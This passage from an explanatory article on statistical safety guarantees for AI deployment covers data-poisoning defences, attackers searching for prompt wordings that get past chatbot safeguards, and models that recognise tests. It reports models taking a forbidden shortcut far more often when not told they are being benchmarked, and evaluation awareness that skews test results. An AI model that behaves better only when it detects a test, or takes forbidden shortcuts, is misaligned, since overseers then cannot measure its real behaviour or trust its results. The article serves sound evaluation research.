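Their defence, *Panacea*, caps the importance weights. The cap is calculated from two numbers the user chooses: the largest number of corrupted records to guard against and the largest increase in the lower bound to allow. For 49 corrupted records and an allowed increase of 0.1, the cap is about 3.1. If the policy must then beat the baseline by an extra 0.1 to pass, the original guarantee holds despite the corruption.

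With this setting and ordinary importance sampling, the attack failed in both simulations for every number of forgeries tested, up to about 150. With an allowed increase of 5, Panacea gave almost no protection, since 49 or 50 forgeries still succeeded. A tight cap also reduces the weights of genuine records, so good policies fail more often. The weakest point is the limit on the number of corrupted records. A team may have little basis for setting it without knowing which records are corrupt, and if the team knew that, it would delete them.

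### Users who search for harmful prompts

An average harm rate weights each prompt by how often people send it, but someone who wants a harmful response chooses prompts by whether they work. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A test on random wordings would give a harm rate of 0.01%, but a program that tried 50,000 independent wordings would have a more than 99% chance of finding one that works. The user could then send that prompt repeatedly or share it, and the harm rate for those requests would be close to 100%.

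The total variation bound doesn't help when attackers choose the prompts, because they concentrate on prompts that almost never occur in ordinary use. The distance between the test and deployment distributions is then close to 1, so the bound allows almost any harm rate.

Adding attackers to the test in their true proportion doesn't solve the problem either. If they send one prompt in 10,000, they can raise the average by at most 0.01 points, even if they succeed every time and cause most of the serious damage. The evaluator needs to know how much harm an attacker can cause with a given amount of effort. This depends on the worst prompts the attacker can find, and attackers change their prompts when the developer changes the safeguards. Testing on attacks that worked against the previous model can give a valid bound for those attacks but little information about the next ones.

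### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also respond differently because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts when it detects a test and to 8% otherwise. Even if an evaluator drew independent prompts, kept them out of training and labelled every response correctly, the chatbot would still pass a test with a 5% limit. The resulting bound would be valid for the 1% rate but would not cover the 8% rate that users would face.

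A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Evaluators can prevent this for ordinary prompts by drawing them at random from real use and presenting them in exactly the same way, so the model has no cue to tell the test from deployment. This doesn't work for rare and extreme situations, because evaluators usually have to invent them.

Developers have reported the problem in their *system cards*, the technical reports they publish with new models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic withheld its full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios involving blackmail and other crimes. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often said it was in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in similar real situations.

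A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal of test recognition in the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the signal correctly ranked a random test prompt against a random real one more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. Counting the responses that show recognition is therefore a poor way to measure it.

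The 70% figure needs some caution. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the real ones from ordinary conversations, so the two sets also differed in topic and style. Heidari and colleagues picked the best layer by its score on the same prompts, which inflates that score.

The important question for a safety guarantee is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Later models give more reason for concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that recognising a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that the system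 card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In one task that offered a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%.

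This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, if a test contained such a cue and real use didn't, the rate in real use would be nearly five times the measured rate. More test cases would make the 7% estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### Testing again during use

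A guarantee does not have to last forever, since the developer can keep checking random samples of real responses and withdraw the model if the harm rate rises. This removes much of the problem, because the samples come from the people who use the system, and the model has no test to recognise if the checks are invisible to it. If measured harm clearly exceeds the certified bound, the developer also learns that conditions have probably changed.

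But the developer learns this only after the harm has happened. Suppose the chatbot in the first example answers a million prompts a day and reviewers check 100 of the responses. When dose questions become common, the harm rate rises to 10.8%. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the reviewers need about 445 responses to show, with 95% confidence, that a rate this high is above 5%. Checking that many takes four and a half days, during which the chatbot gives about 480,000 harmful responses. If the rate had risen only to 6%, the reviewers would need about 15,000 responses, or 150 days.

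These figures assume a single check at a time chosen in advance. A team that checks every day needs a method that allows for repeated looks, such as e-values, and these usually take somewhat longer. Each renewal needs its own share of delta, as in any repeated safety test. Each renewal covers the period that produced the sample, so it applies to future users only if the next month resembles the last.

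Automatic checkers can shorten the delay, and online risk control can adjust a model after every checked answer. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would reduce the number of harmful responses in the example to about 4,800 with the same number of checks, though the first users may send different prompts from later ones.

Some harms, such as those from a missed diagnosis, take months to appear, and collecting more samples does not reveal them sooner. New evidence can also change a developer's view of models it has already released. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

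Monitoring therefore works best for harms that are frequent, quick to detect and reversible, and it works only if the developer has a safe policy to fall back on. If a harm is so severe that one occurrence is unacceptable, monitoring comes too late, because the harm must occur before the developer learns that the guarantee has failed.
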